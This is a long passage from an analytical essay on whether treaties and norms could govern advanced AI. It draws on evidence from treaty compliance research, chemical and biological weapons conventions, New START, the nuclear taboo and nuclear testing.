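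Their case against a stronger central body is less convincing. They argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that help inspectors control nuclear materials, but the supply of advanced chips is one. They are right that no single agency could handle everything from biased hiring software to autonomous weapons. That does not rule out an agency that only monitors large training runs. Such monitoring would need inspectors, and better coordination among existing bodies would not provide them.

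### A definition that became law

The OECD has already had some influence on binding law. Its 2019 recommendation on AI included a definition of an AI system, which it revised in November 2023 while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal for the Act defined AI by listing programming techniques, and critics complained that the list could cover ordinary statistical software. The final Act of 2024 follows the OECD definition closely. In both texts, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A recital in the Act says the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe's convention, which is a treaty, uses almost the same wording.

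The wording changed little, but under the Act it helps to decide whether a company has legal duties and could face fines. The OECD had given European legislators a definition that many governments already accepted. The EU also influenced the OECD, because EU countries are members and the OECD revised its text with the Act in view. But a shared definition is an easy case, since all sides gain from using the same words and nobody has to stop building anything.

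### When soft law takes a treaty's place

Soft law can also substitute for a treaty, because a government that has signed a declaration can tell voters it has acted, which may reduce the pressure for something stronger. Governments that failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Rio summit adopted a non-binding statement of principles instead, and more than thirty years later there is still no global forest treaty. A defender of soft law could say that the alternative was no agreement at all, and the outcome alone does not show who is right.

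Companies have a similar incentive to offer voluntary codes in place of laws. Roberts and colleagues point out that firms have the least to gain from strict rules on their own products. In 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies, after concluding that the partnership had not changed its members' attitudes.

Shaffer and Pollack add that states sometimes use soft law to undermine binding law. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. World trade law gives weight to the voluntary standards of the Codex Alimentarius, an international food standards body, so a change in those standards could affect a binding trade case. Governments began to fight over these supposedly voluntary texts as if they were treaties, which removed much of the flexibility that makes soft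 law attractive. Shaffer and Pollack expect the two kinds of law to support each other when powerful states agree, and to undermine each other when those states disagree over who gains.

This condition is a serious problem for AI, because the United States and China each want to lead. If a binding limit seemed to favour one of them, the other could promote a rival declaration and use it to argue that the limit was not the accepted rule. The two governments are more likely to build on soft law for hotlines and accident reports, where neither gives up much.

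A soft agreement is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it includes a next step. In 1985, governments that could not yet agree on CFC limits set a target date for doing so. The latest agreement in Geneva on autonomous weapons extends the talks but sets no such target.

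## Whether treaties change what states do

Governments keep most of the treaties they join, usually without anyone having to punish them. The managerial school finds this record encouraging. But governments choose which treaties to join and tend to avoid those they expect to break, which scholars call a selection effect. A member that keeps its promise might have behaved the same way without the treaty, so its compliance alone does not show that the treaty changed its behavior.

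An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 governments can join a ban on a weapon, and the ban changes nobody's conduct. Sixty have little use for the weapon, and 90 per cent of them do without it whether or not they join. The other 40 want it, and only 20 per cent of them do without it. If 50 governments from the first group and five from the second join, 84 per cent of members do without the weapon, compared with 36 per cent of non-members. Anyone who simply compared members with non-members would attribute a difference of 48 percentage points to a ban that had no effect.

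### Easy promises and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, used a story to explain the problem. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. At their concerts, she counts no more mistakes than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, so her count means little unless she knows how hard the music was.

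A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A worldwide cap of 10³⁰ FLOP on AI training runs would have perfect compliance for now, because no developer could come near it. The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would be very deep, since developers have already passed it. States' good record of complying with easier treaties is weak evidence of how well they would comply with this cap.

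Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggested using conditions at the time of signing, or the trend before it, to estimate this roughly. By that standard, many arms control agreements were shallow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was not building any more and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Their next agreement, in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

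Downs and colleagues were also unimpressed by the Montreal Protocol, citing economists who thought it mostly formalized cuts in CFCs that producers were already prepared to make. That objection is fair for the first round of cuts but harder to apply to the later decision to end production altogether. By then, the protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a strong reason to take part.

One paper's main claim is that deeper treaties need stronger penalties. In its model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, threatening to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating. But even a threat to end cooperation for good cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

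The game used earlier can show the same thing. Let x be the depth of an agreement. Mutual breach is worth 1 to each state, as before, and mutual restraint is worth 1 + x. A state that cheats a faithful partner gets a further x²/2 on top of that. When x is 2, these are the familiar payoffs of 1, 3 and 5. If the partner notices at once and suspends cooperation for n rounds, cheating does not pay as long as

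x²/2 ≤ x(d + d² + … + dⁿ), or x ≤ 2(d + d² + … + dⁿ).

With a discount factor d of 0.9, the punishment has to last as long as the table shows.

| Depth of agreement (x) | Gain from mutual restraint, per round | Extra gain from cheating once | Rounds of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 128 | 21 |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | No length is enough |

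The result assumes that as a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. If both grew at the same rate, punishments would not have to last longer under a deep treaty than under a shallow one. The assumption seems reasonable for AI. A state that breaks a mild limit gets a slightly better model than its rivals, but a state that breaks a strict limit may be the only one with advanced AI.

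Some history fits the model. Under the old world trade rules, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When countries agreed to much deeper commitments in 1994, they also made retaliation close to automatic. Oil pollution at sea is another example. For more than two decades governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged, but tankers exceeded the limits many times over. Then a new agreement required separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Nearly all owners installed the tanks, although they were expensive and took up cargo space. The managerial school credits transparency, which is partly right because a missing tank is much easier to find than an illegal discharge in mid-ocean, but owners also had good reason to fear detention.

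The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race fit the theory less well, because they made deep cuts without providing for any penalties. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, for example, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the country would have armed less without the treaties than its past behaviour suggests. The reply has some force, but it comes close to protecting the theory from any counterexample, because whenever states make deep cuts without the threat of punishment, one can say that they had stopped wanting the weapons.

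In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) tried to test the link between depth and enforcement more systematically. He and two colleagues scored 50 environmental agreements that included the United States as a party. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

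Downs called his measure of depth "admittedly crude", and the problem is serious. He scored each treaty by how much behaviour had changed since governments signed it. If a new technology made pollution cheaper to avoid, his measure attributed the change to the treaty, an error he had warned about two years earlier. The correlation also doesn't show that penalties made the deep treaties work, because governments may add penalties to the treaties they care about most and would have tried hardest to keep. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that governments think enforcement matters when they have a lot to lose.

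Downs also compared two ways of building a treaty. Fourteen of the agreements had started with many members, soft obligations and weak enforcement, in the hope that talking would gradually change members' minds. Seven had started with fewer members and stricter rules, and admitted others later. The second group achieved more, even allowing for size, and its membership grew by an average of 308 per cent. Nearly a third of the first group seemed to have achieved nothing. Seven treaties are a small sample, and the comparison uses the same crude scores, but it gives some support for starting an AI treaty with the few countries that can build advanced models.

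### A promise about foreign currency

The most careful argument about selection effects concerns a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise to let their residents obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other current bills. Members choose whether and when to accept this obligation. They cannot withdraw from it afterwards, and the IMF seldom penalises those who break it. Researchers can therefore compare members that made the promise with members that did not.

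Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, analysed 133 countries over several decades, controlling for economic growth, reserves, trade shocks and how long a country had gone without restrictions. In the same circumstances, a country that had made the commitment had a 69 per cent probability of restricting payments, compared with 87 per cent for one that had not. The difference was greatest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had lifted its last restrictions. It had disappeared by the sixth year, because governments that had gone that long without restrictions rarely reimposed them.

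Simmons concluded that the legal promise helped governments through the first fragile years. She thought markets enforced it, because investors would avoid a country that broke the promise. The IMF's influence seemed weak, since countries borrowing from it were more likely to impose restrictions. Governments also complied more when their neighbours did and when they had a reputation for the rule of law at home. Being a democracy made little difference once she accounted for the rule of law.

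Her results suggest that law changes states' conduct even without a powerful state to enforce it, which the realists described earlier would find hard to explain. But the kind of enforcement she described may not exist for AI. Investors lose money when a country blocks their payments, but they would not obviously lose money if it secretly trained a more capable model, and some would want to invest in the company that trained it.

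Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined Simmons's data for 1967 to 1997 to see what governments did before they signed. In the raw figures, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, and the others did so in 76 per cent. But much of the change came before signing, as the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over about four years. After allowing for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish governments in those four years from governments that had already signed.

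The IMF's practice explains part of the pattern. Its staff first encouraged a country to remove its restrictions, and usually suggested the legal commitment only after the country had done so. Some governments may also have favored open markets more than one would expect from their economic statistics. That preference makes a government more likely both to sign and to comply, so a researcher who cannot measure it will mistake its effects for the treaty's.

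Von Stein dealt with this by jointly estimating which countries signed, which signatories imposed restrictions, and which non-signatories did. Her method allows for hidden causes that affect both signing and conduct. Countries that signed when their circumstances made it unlikely were also less inclined to impose restrictions, with a correlation of −0.53. After she corrected for this, the commitment lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the effect estimated with the standard method.

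In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that selection was a real problem but disputed von Stein's correction for it. The correction relies on strong assumptions about how the hidden causes are distributed, which nobody can check directly, and they argued that selection explained little of the gap between the two sets of results. They also objected to the choice in von Stein's title between constraining and screening, because a treaty can screen out governments that would not comply and still constrain those that join.

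Another reply to von Stein is that a government that removes its restrictions to qualify for Article VIII has changed its conduct because of the treaty, even before it signs. Von Stein considered a version of this argument and thought it unlikely, partly because some governments reimposed restrictions after signing. But she also suggested that the prospect of membership might persuade some states to reform, and her method would have trouble distinguishing those states from ones that had decided to reform anyway.

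Von Stein also saw some use in screening. If joining is demanding enough to put off a government that means to cheat, other countries can use membership to judge whom to trust. An AI treaty could screen countries by requiring them to register their chips and admit inspectors before becoming full members. But her results suggest that such a treaty would be fragile, because a legal promise does little to hold a government back once its reasons for signing have gone.

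### Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A treaty that changes monetary policy may do little to restrain weapons programs. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied a closer parallel in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), testing whether countries that ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Comparing members with non-members would again be misleading, since many countries joined because they did not want the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore accounted for each government's general willingness to commit to treaties, its security, and its technical capacity. They still found that ratification was associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

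This result matters because it concerns a binding treaty on a powerful weapon, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check civilian reactors and fuel. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. But a government's general willingness to join treaties is a rough guide to what it thinks about one particular weapon. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991 only after it had dismantled its six bombs, so its membership reflected a decision it had already made.

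American policy also makes the treaty's own effect harder to judge. The United States promised to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for a bomb, and it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear programmes. The treaty made such pressure easier to justify, since American officials could point to a member's promise not to build nuclear weapons. But it did not stop Iraq, also a member, from running a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The programme's full extent became known only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors afterwards gained wider powers in countries that agreed to this.

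The treaty's results are therefore encouraging for an AI agreement that limits most countries but not the few leading ones. They are weaker evidence about an agreement that would bind the leading countries, because the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all five still have their weapons.

### What 224 studies add up to

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) pools the results of many studies, as medical researchers do with trials of the same treatment. The researchers searched more than 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties, 82 of which gave enough detail to be combined. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do international treaties work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of the researchers.

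Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. A few treaties seemed to do harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. It suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for ignoring them.

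Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was including enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no link with better results. This supports the case for treaties with penalties and suggests that reports and inspections may not be enough for AI.

But advocates of norms can cite the same study. Its estimates of a treaty's effect were larger when measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. A treaty binds a state only after those later steps, so one would expect the opposite if legal duty were the main cause. Hoffman and colleagues inferred that treaties work mainly through socialisation, meaning that governments adopt new expectations as they negotiate and sign. The two findings are compatible, because states might come to accept a rule during negotiations and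 still need the threat of penalties to keep to it later.

The evidence for socialisation is weaker than the evidence for enforcement, although neither is strong. Poirier and Hoffman say only that the timing "could suggest" socialisation. They were right to be cautious, because a strong effect at signing would also appear if governments sign when they are ready to comply. In von Stein's data, governments were least likely to restrict payments in the year they signed Article VIII, mainly because the IMF usually would not let them sign until they had stopped.

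The review has other limits. Hoffman and colleagues converted very different outcomes, such as child deaths and arms purchases, to a common statistical scale so they could combine them, but the resulting average does not describe any actual treaty. Few treaties outside trade have real penalties, so the finding on enforcement comes from a small and unusual group. Researchers also sometimes found no effect because they lacked good data. The review gives anyone designing an AI treaty a reason to doubt agreements without enforcement, but it does not show how much enforcement would be enough.

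### Germs and gas

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Signed in 1972, it forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal charge of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its secret weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American accusations led nowhere. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President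 Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

The Biological Weapons Convention required much less change from the United States than from the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and American forces had destroyed their stocks before the Senate approved the convention. Soviet commanders still thought the weapons useful, and no inspectors would check whether they complied. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If other officials believed the same, inspections in both countries might have removed one reason for the Soviet programme.

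Inspection would have been difficult, because a factory that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any treaty would give them, and they still needed four years to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. But a programme as large as the Soviet one would have been much harder to hide than a single laboratory. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

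The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which completed the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared.

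Selection also explains some of this success. Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons in 1985, years before the convention existed, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing them. India is better evidence that the convention changed what a state did. It said publicly in 1992 that it had no chemical weapons, but after joining the convention, it declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes and destroyed all of it by 2009.

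The OPCW's members were patient with states that were slow but cooperative. The United States and Russia both missed the final 2012 deadline, and nobody imposed sanctions. Western governments had helped pay for Russia's destruction plants. The managerial school would have recommended much the same approach, and both countries eventually destroyed their weapons, although the United States finished 11 years late.

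Syria shows how the Chemical Weapons Convention worked with a government that meant to cheat. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the convention, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up. It did so under threat of force, but the convention provided a way to comply and inspectors to check. However, Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people.

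UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for that attack. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end their joint inquiry. In 2018 the OPCW's members gave its staff the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States bombed Syrian bases in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, but Bashar al-Assad's government survived until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new authorities have let inspectors in, and the OPCW suspects that the old programme may have used more than 100 sites that Syria never declared.

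Russia is a harder case because it is much more powerful. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, one of the Novichok group, which Soviet scientists had developed and Russia had never declared. A British woman later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied involvement. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. In 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar poison.

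Members responded by adding Novichok agents to the list of chemicals they must declare, and in 2023 they voted Russia off the OPCW's executive council. Both actions reduced Russia's standing, but only slightly. No member has ever requested one of the convention's challenge inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, did better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, though the two cases differ in other ways. The secret Soviet biological programme began during the Cold War, while the chemical ban took effect after it had ended. Chemical arsenals are also bulkier than biological ones. Inspection worked best on large stockpiles that governments had declared, and was much worse at finding small quantities that a government chose to hide. For AI, that would favour limits on large numbers of chips over limits on a model that someone can copy and store on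 a few disks.

### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the agreement closest to what many people want for AI, a treaty between nuclear rivals with numerical limits and regular inspections. Each country could deploy at most 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. They also exchanged detailed data twice a year. Both met the limits by the February 2018 deadline.

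By the standard of Downs and colleagues, New START's limits were shallow. When the treaty took effect in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the limit. The United States declared 1,800 and had to cut its total by about 14 per cent. The treaty helped mainly by letting each government check what the other had, so neither had to plan for the worst.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, although his government said it would stay within the limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. In January 2025 the State Department reported that it could not establish whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout the previous year. It thought Russia might have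 exceeded the limit slightly at times. There was no sign of a rapid build-up, but American officials were now relying on estimates instead of inspection reports.

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired, provided the United States did too. Trump said the offer sounded like "a good idea", but the United States did not formally agree. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and that day Trump rejected an extension and called for a new and better treaty. American officials have long wanted China to join any such agreement, and China, whose arsenal is much smaller but growing, has refused.

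When New START ended, Russia's foreign ministry said that neither side was bound by it any longer. A week later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would still keep to the treaty's limits for as long as the United States did. His pledge did not bring back inspections, so Russia would have to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the United States was keeping to the limits. Both countries had spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, and without inspectors each would find it harder to tell whether the other had started doing so.

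## Whether norms hold when breaking them pays

Since New START expired, restraint over deployed warheads has depended on what the American and Russian governments expect of each other. Other rules between states have long worked this way, either with no treaty in force or with an important country outside the treaty. Anyone who hopes norms could limit AI can learn from these rules, but mainly from cases where a government stood to gain by breaking them, because restraint by a government that has no use for a weapon isn't evidence that a norm holds it back.

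### Nuclear weapons in war

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. The law behind this record is weak. In a non-binding 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state fighting for its survival. No nuclear power has joined the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons, and the United States has never adopted a general policy of not using them first.

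The usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is deterrence, because a nuclear attack on a nuclear power invites another in return. Deterrence accounts well for American and Soviet restraint towards each other, but it does not explain why the United States spared enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, therefore called the deterrence account "either wrong or incomplete". She allowed that luck had played a part, but argued that a taboo had also developed, meaning an especially strong norm that makes people recoil from an act instead of weighing it like any other option. In a 2007 book with the same title, she examined four wars in which American leaders considered nuclear weapons: the war with Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991.

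The first case shows what decisions looked like without a taboo. In 1945 Truman and his advisers discussed where and how to use the atomic bomb, and spent little time on whether to use it. Five years later, Chinese armies were driving American troops back through Korea, and the Soviet Union had only a few atomic bombs. When Truman told reporters in November 1950 that his government was considering using nuclear weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to object. Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, was more willing to use them. According to the minutes of a meeting that March, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons.

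The minutes count against a strong version of Tannenwald's argument, since leaders who had internalised a taboo would not plan to get rid of it. But they are good evidence that Eisenhower and Dulles thought other people held one and that breaking it would be damaging. The two men also had military reasons for caution, because the United States wanted to save its bombs for a war in Europe and Korea offered few suitable targets.

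The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although about 58,000 Americans died there. In early 1968, while North Vietnamese troops besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland began planning for nuclear strikes, and President Johnson stopped the work when he learned of it. In 1972 Richard Nixon told Henry Kissinger that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than a milder option, and Kissinger answered that this would be too much. Here again, following the norm also served American interests. Scientists studying the question for the Pentagon in the 1960s concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little against troops hidden in forests, and that American bases would make much better targets if anyone gave the enemy such weapons.

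During the Gulf War, Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, asked a small team to work out what a nuclear attack on Iraqi divisions would take. He wrote in his memoirs that the answer unnerved him, and he had the study destroyed. James Baker, then secretary of state, later revealed that President George H. W. Bush had decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. In public, the administration left Iraq unsure whether it would use them. This private decision is better evidence of a norm than a speech would be, because a government that only wanted to look restrained would not have hidden its decision. But Bush's army could win without nuclear weapons, so he had less to gain from breaking the norm.

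In 2005 Tannenwald described how a rationalist would explain the same history. Nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them, so every nuclear power gains from a convention against using them. The United States would lose the most if other countries came to see nuclear weapons as usable, because it has the strongest conventional forces. The political scientist T. V. Paul therefore preferred to call non-use a "tradition", which governments keep up partly to protect their reputations and avoid setting a precedent.

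It is hard to tell from these four wars whether the non-use of nuclear weapons reflects a taboo or a tradition, because at no point after 1945 would a nuclear strike clearly have won a war with acceptable consequences. The records do show that objections from allies and officials gave leaders more reason not to strike. Deterrence alone would not have led Attlee to make his journey or Eisenhower to complain.

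### What American voters would accept

If Americans in general had absorbed a nuclear taboo, they would reject nuclear weapons even when those weapons worked better. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested this by asking Americans to read an invented news story. In it, al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and the president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles. Different groups read different estimates of the chance of success, while the expected civilian deaths stayed about the same. When both kinds of strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance was 45 per cent, just over half did. Those who still opposed a nuclear strike mostly worried that it would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

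Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested a much more serious moral violation. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can send the army on to Tehran, where another 20,000 Americans would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others read that it would kill two million. In both groups, just over 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered the strike, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

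Another version of the story offered a peace deal that would have left Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with only a spiritual role. More than 40 per cent of respondents still chose to kill 100,000 people. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* interprets this result as a desire for revenge. Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans had internalised neither the nuclear taboo nor a strong norm against killing civilians.

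Later work suggests that such percentages are not fixed. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on variations of the Iran scenario run from 2019 onwards. Answers depended on the context and the person, and the study examined the effects of political identity, gender and an inclination to punish. It warns against assuming that leaders would act predictably in a crisis or avoid using nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 review essay, accepts that the surveys are impressive evidence about public attitudes but calls the literature "theoretically problematic" as a way to understand non-use.

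There are good reasons for that doubt. The people in these experiments knew exactly what each option would achieve, which no president does. They spent a few minutes on the question and would not have to give the order or face the consequences. Many were also approving a decision someone else had already made, and people tend to support their president at the start of a war. The surveys show that a president who broke the taboo would probably not face immediate anger from most voters, so fear of losing an election is a weak explanation for non-use, but they don't measure whether the president, or the officers and allies around him, would think breaking it wrong.

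Schwartz (2024) quotes a prediction by American officials early in the Cold War that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that "many more, proportionately" would doubt its justice in other countries, especially in Western Europe.

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. He found that players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Players might have wanted to look responsible in front of colleagues, but since using a nuclear weapon in a game kills nobody, one might have expected more of them to try it.

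Russia's war in Ukraine has put new pressure on the norm. In autumn 2022, American officials worried that Russia might use a nuclear weapon as its troops retreated, and Xi Jinping publicly opposed any such use. Russia did not use one, but historians will need its private records to say why. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating words that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, they set no timetable for talks on nuclear risks and did not mention reducing their arsenals. The declaration did not require them to give anything up, so it is weak evidence of what any of them would do if he were losing a war.

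### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. International lawyers generally hold that signatories must not undermine the treaty before it takes effect, but this duty is much weaker than the one a treaty in force would create.

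Nuclear testing nearly stopped anyway. Countries have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The rate fell from about 40 a year to fewer than one every two years. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. The United States continued its pause even after the Senate voted against ratifying the test ban treaty in 1999. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, drew sanctions, and have not tested since. Only North Korea has tested in this century, most recently in 2017.

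Self-interest explains much of the American record. The United States carried out more than half of all nuclear tests, and since the 1990s it has checked its weapons with supercomputers and laboratory experiments. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The ban fits Carr's account of rules that the leading power finds both virtuous and convenient. Self-interest explains China's record less well, because China had carried out only about 45 tests when it signed, and the ban froze it in an inferior position.

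In October 2025, shortly before he met Xi, Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing the weapons themselves. Nobody could tell whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights, and statements by his vice-president and defence secretary did not settle it. A few days later Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

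The American government then accused its rivals of having tested first. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that China had set off an underground explosion on 22 June 2020. He based this on a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded in Kazakhstan, which he put at about ten tonnes of explosive power, according to the Slovak newspaper Pravda's *Rusko varuje USA pred obnovením jadrových testov, hovorí o hrozbe domino efektu*. Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, warned that an American test would cause a domino effect. In March another American official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the United States had not decided what to test but would not rule out a full underground explosion, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. He called it an "intolerable disadvantage"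 for the United States to hold back while others tested.

China and Russia deny the charges, and the available seismic data on the 2020 event are inconclusive, as Daryl Kimball explains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty's monitoring stations already operate and can detect large explosions anywhere, but a very small one may go undetected or look like an earthquake. Short-notice inspections could help settle such cases, but they cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

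The assurance game shows how an unresolved suspicion can undo a norm that both sides want to keep. In its simplest version, restraint was the better choice for a state that was more than 50 per cent sure of its partner. Suppose American officials start out 70 per cent sure that China is keeping the ban. Suppose also that a suspicious tremor would turn up over some period with probability 0.1 if China is honest, because of earthquakes and mining, and with probability 0.5 if it is cheating. Once the tremor occurs, the probability that China is honest falls to

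(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32.

On these invented figures, one tremor is enough to make testing look like the better choice, although China may have done nothing. Now let inspectors visit the site, and suppose they would find traces of 80 per cent of real tests. If they find nothing, the probability of honesty becomes

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.7,

which is where it began. Inspectors who are far from perfect could therefore rescue the norm.

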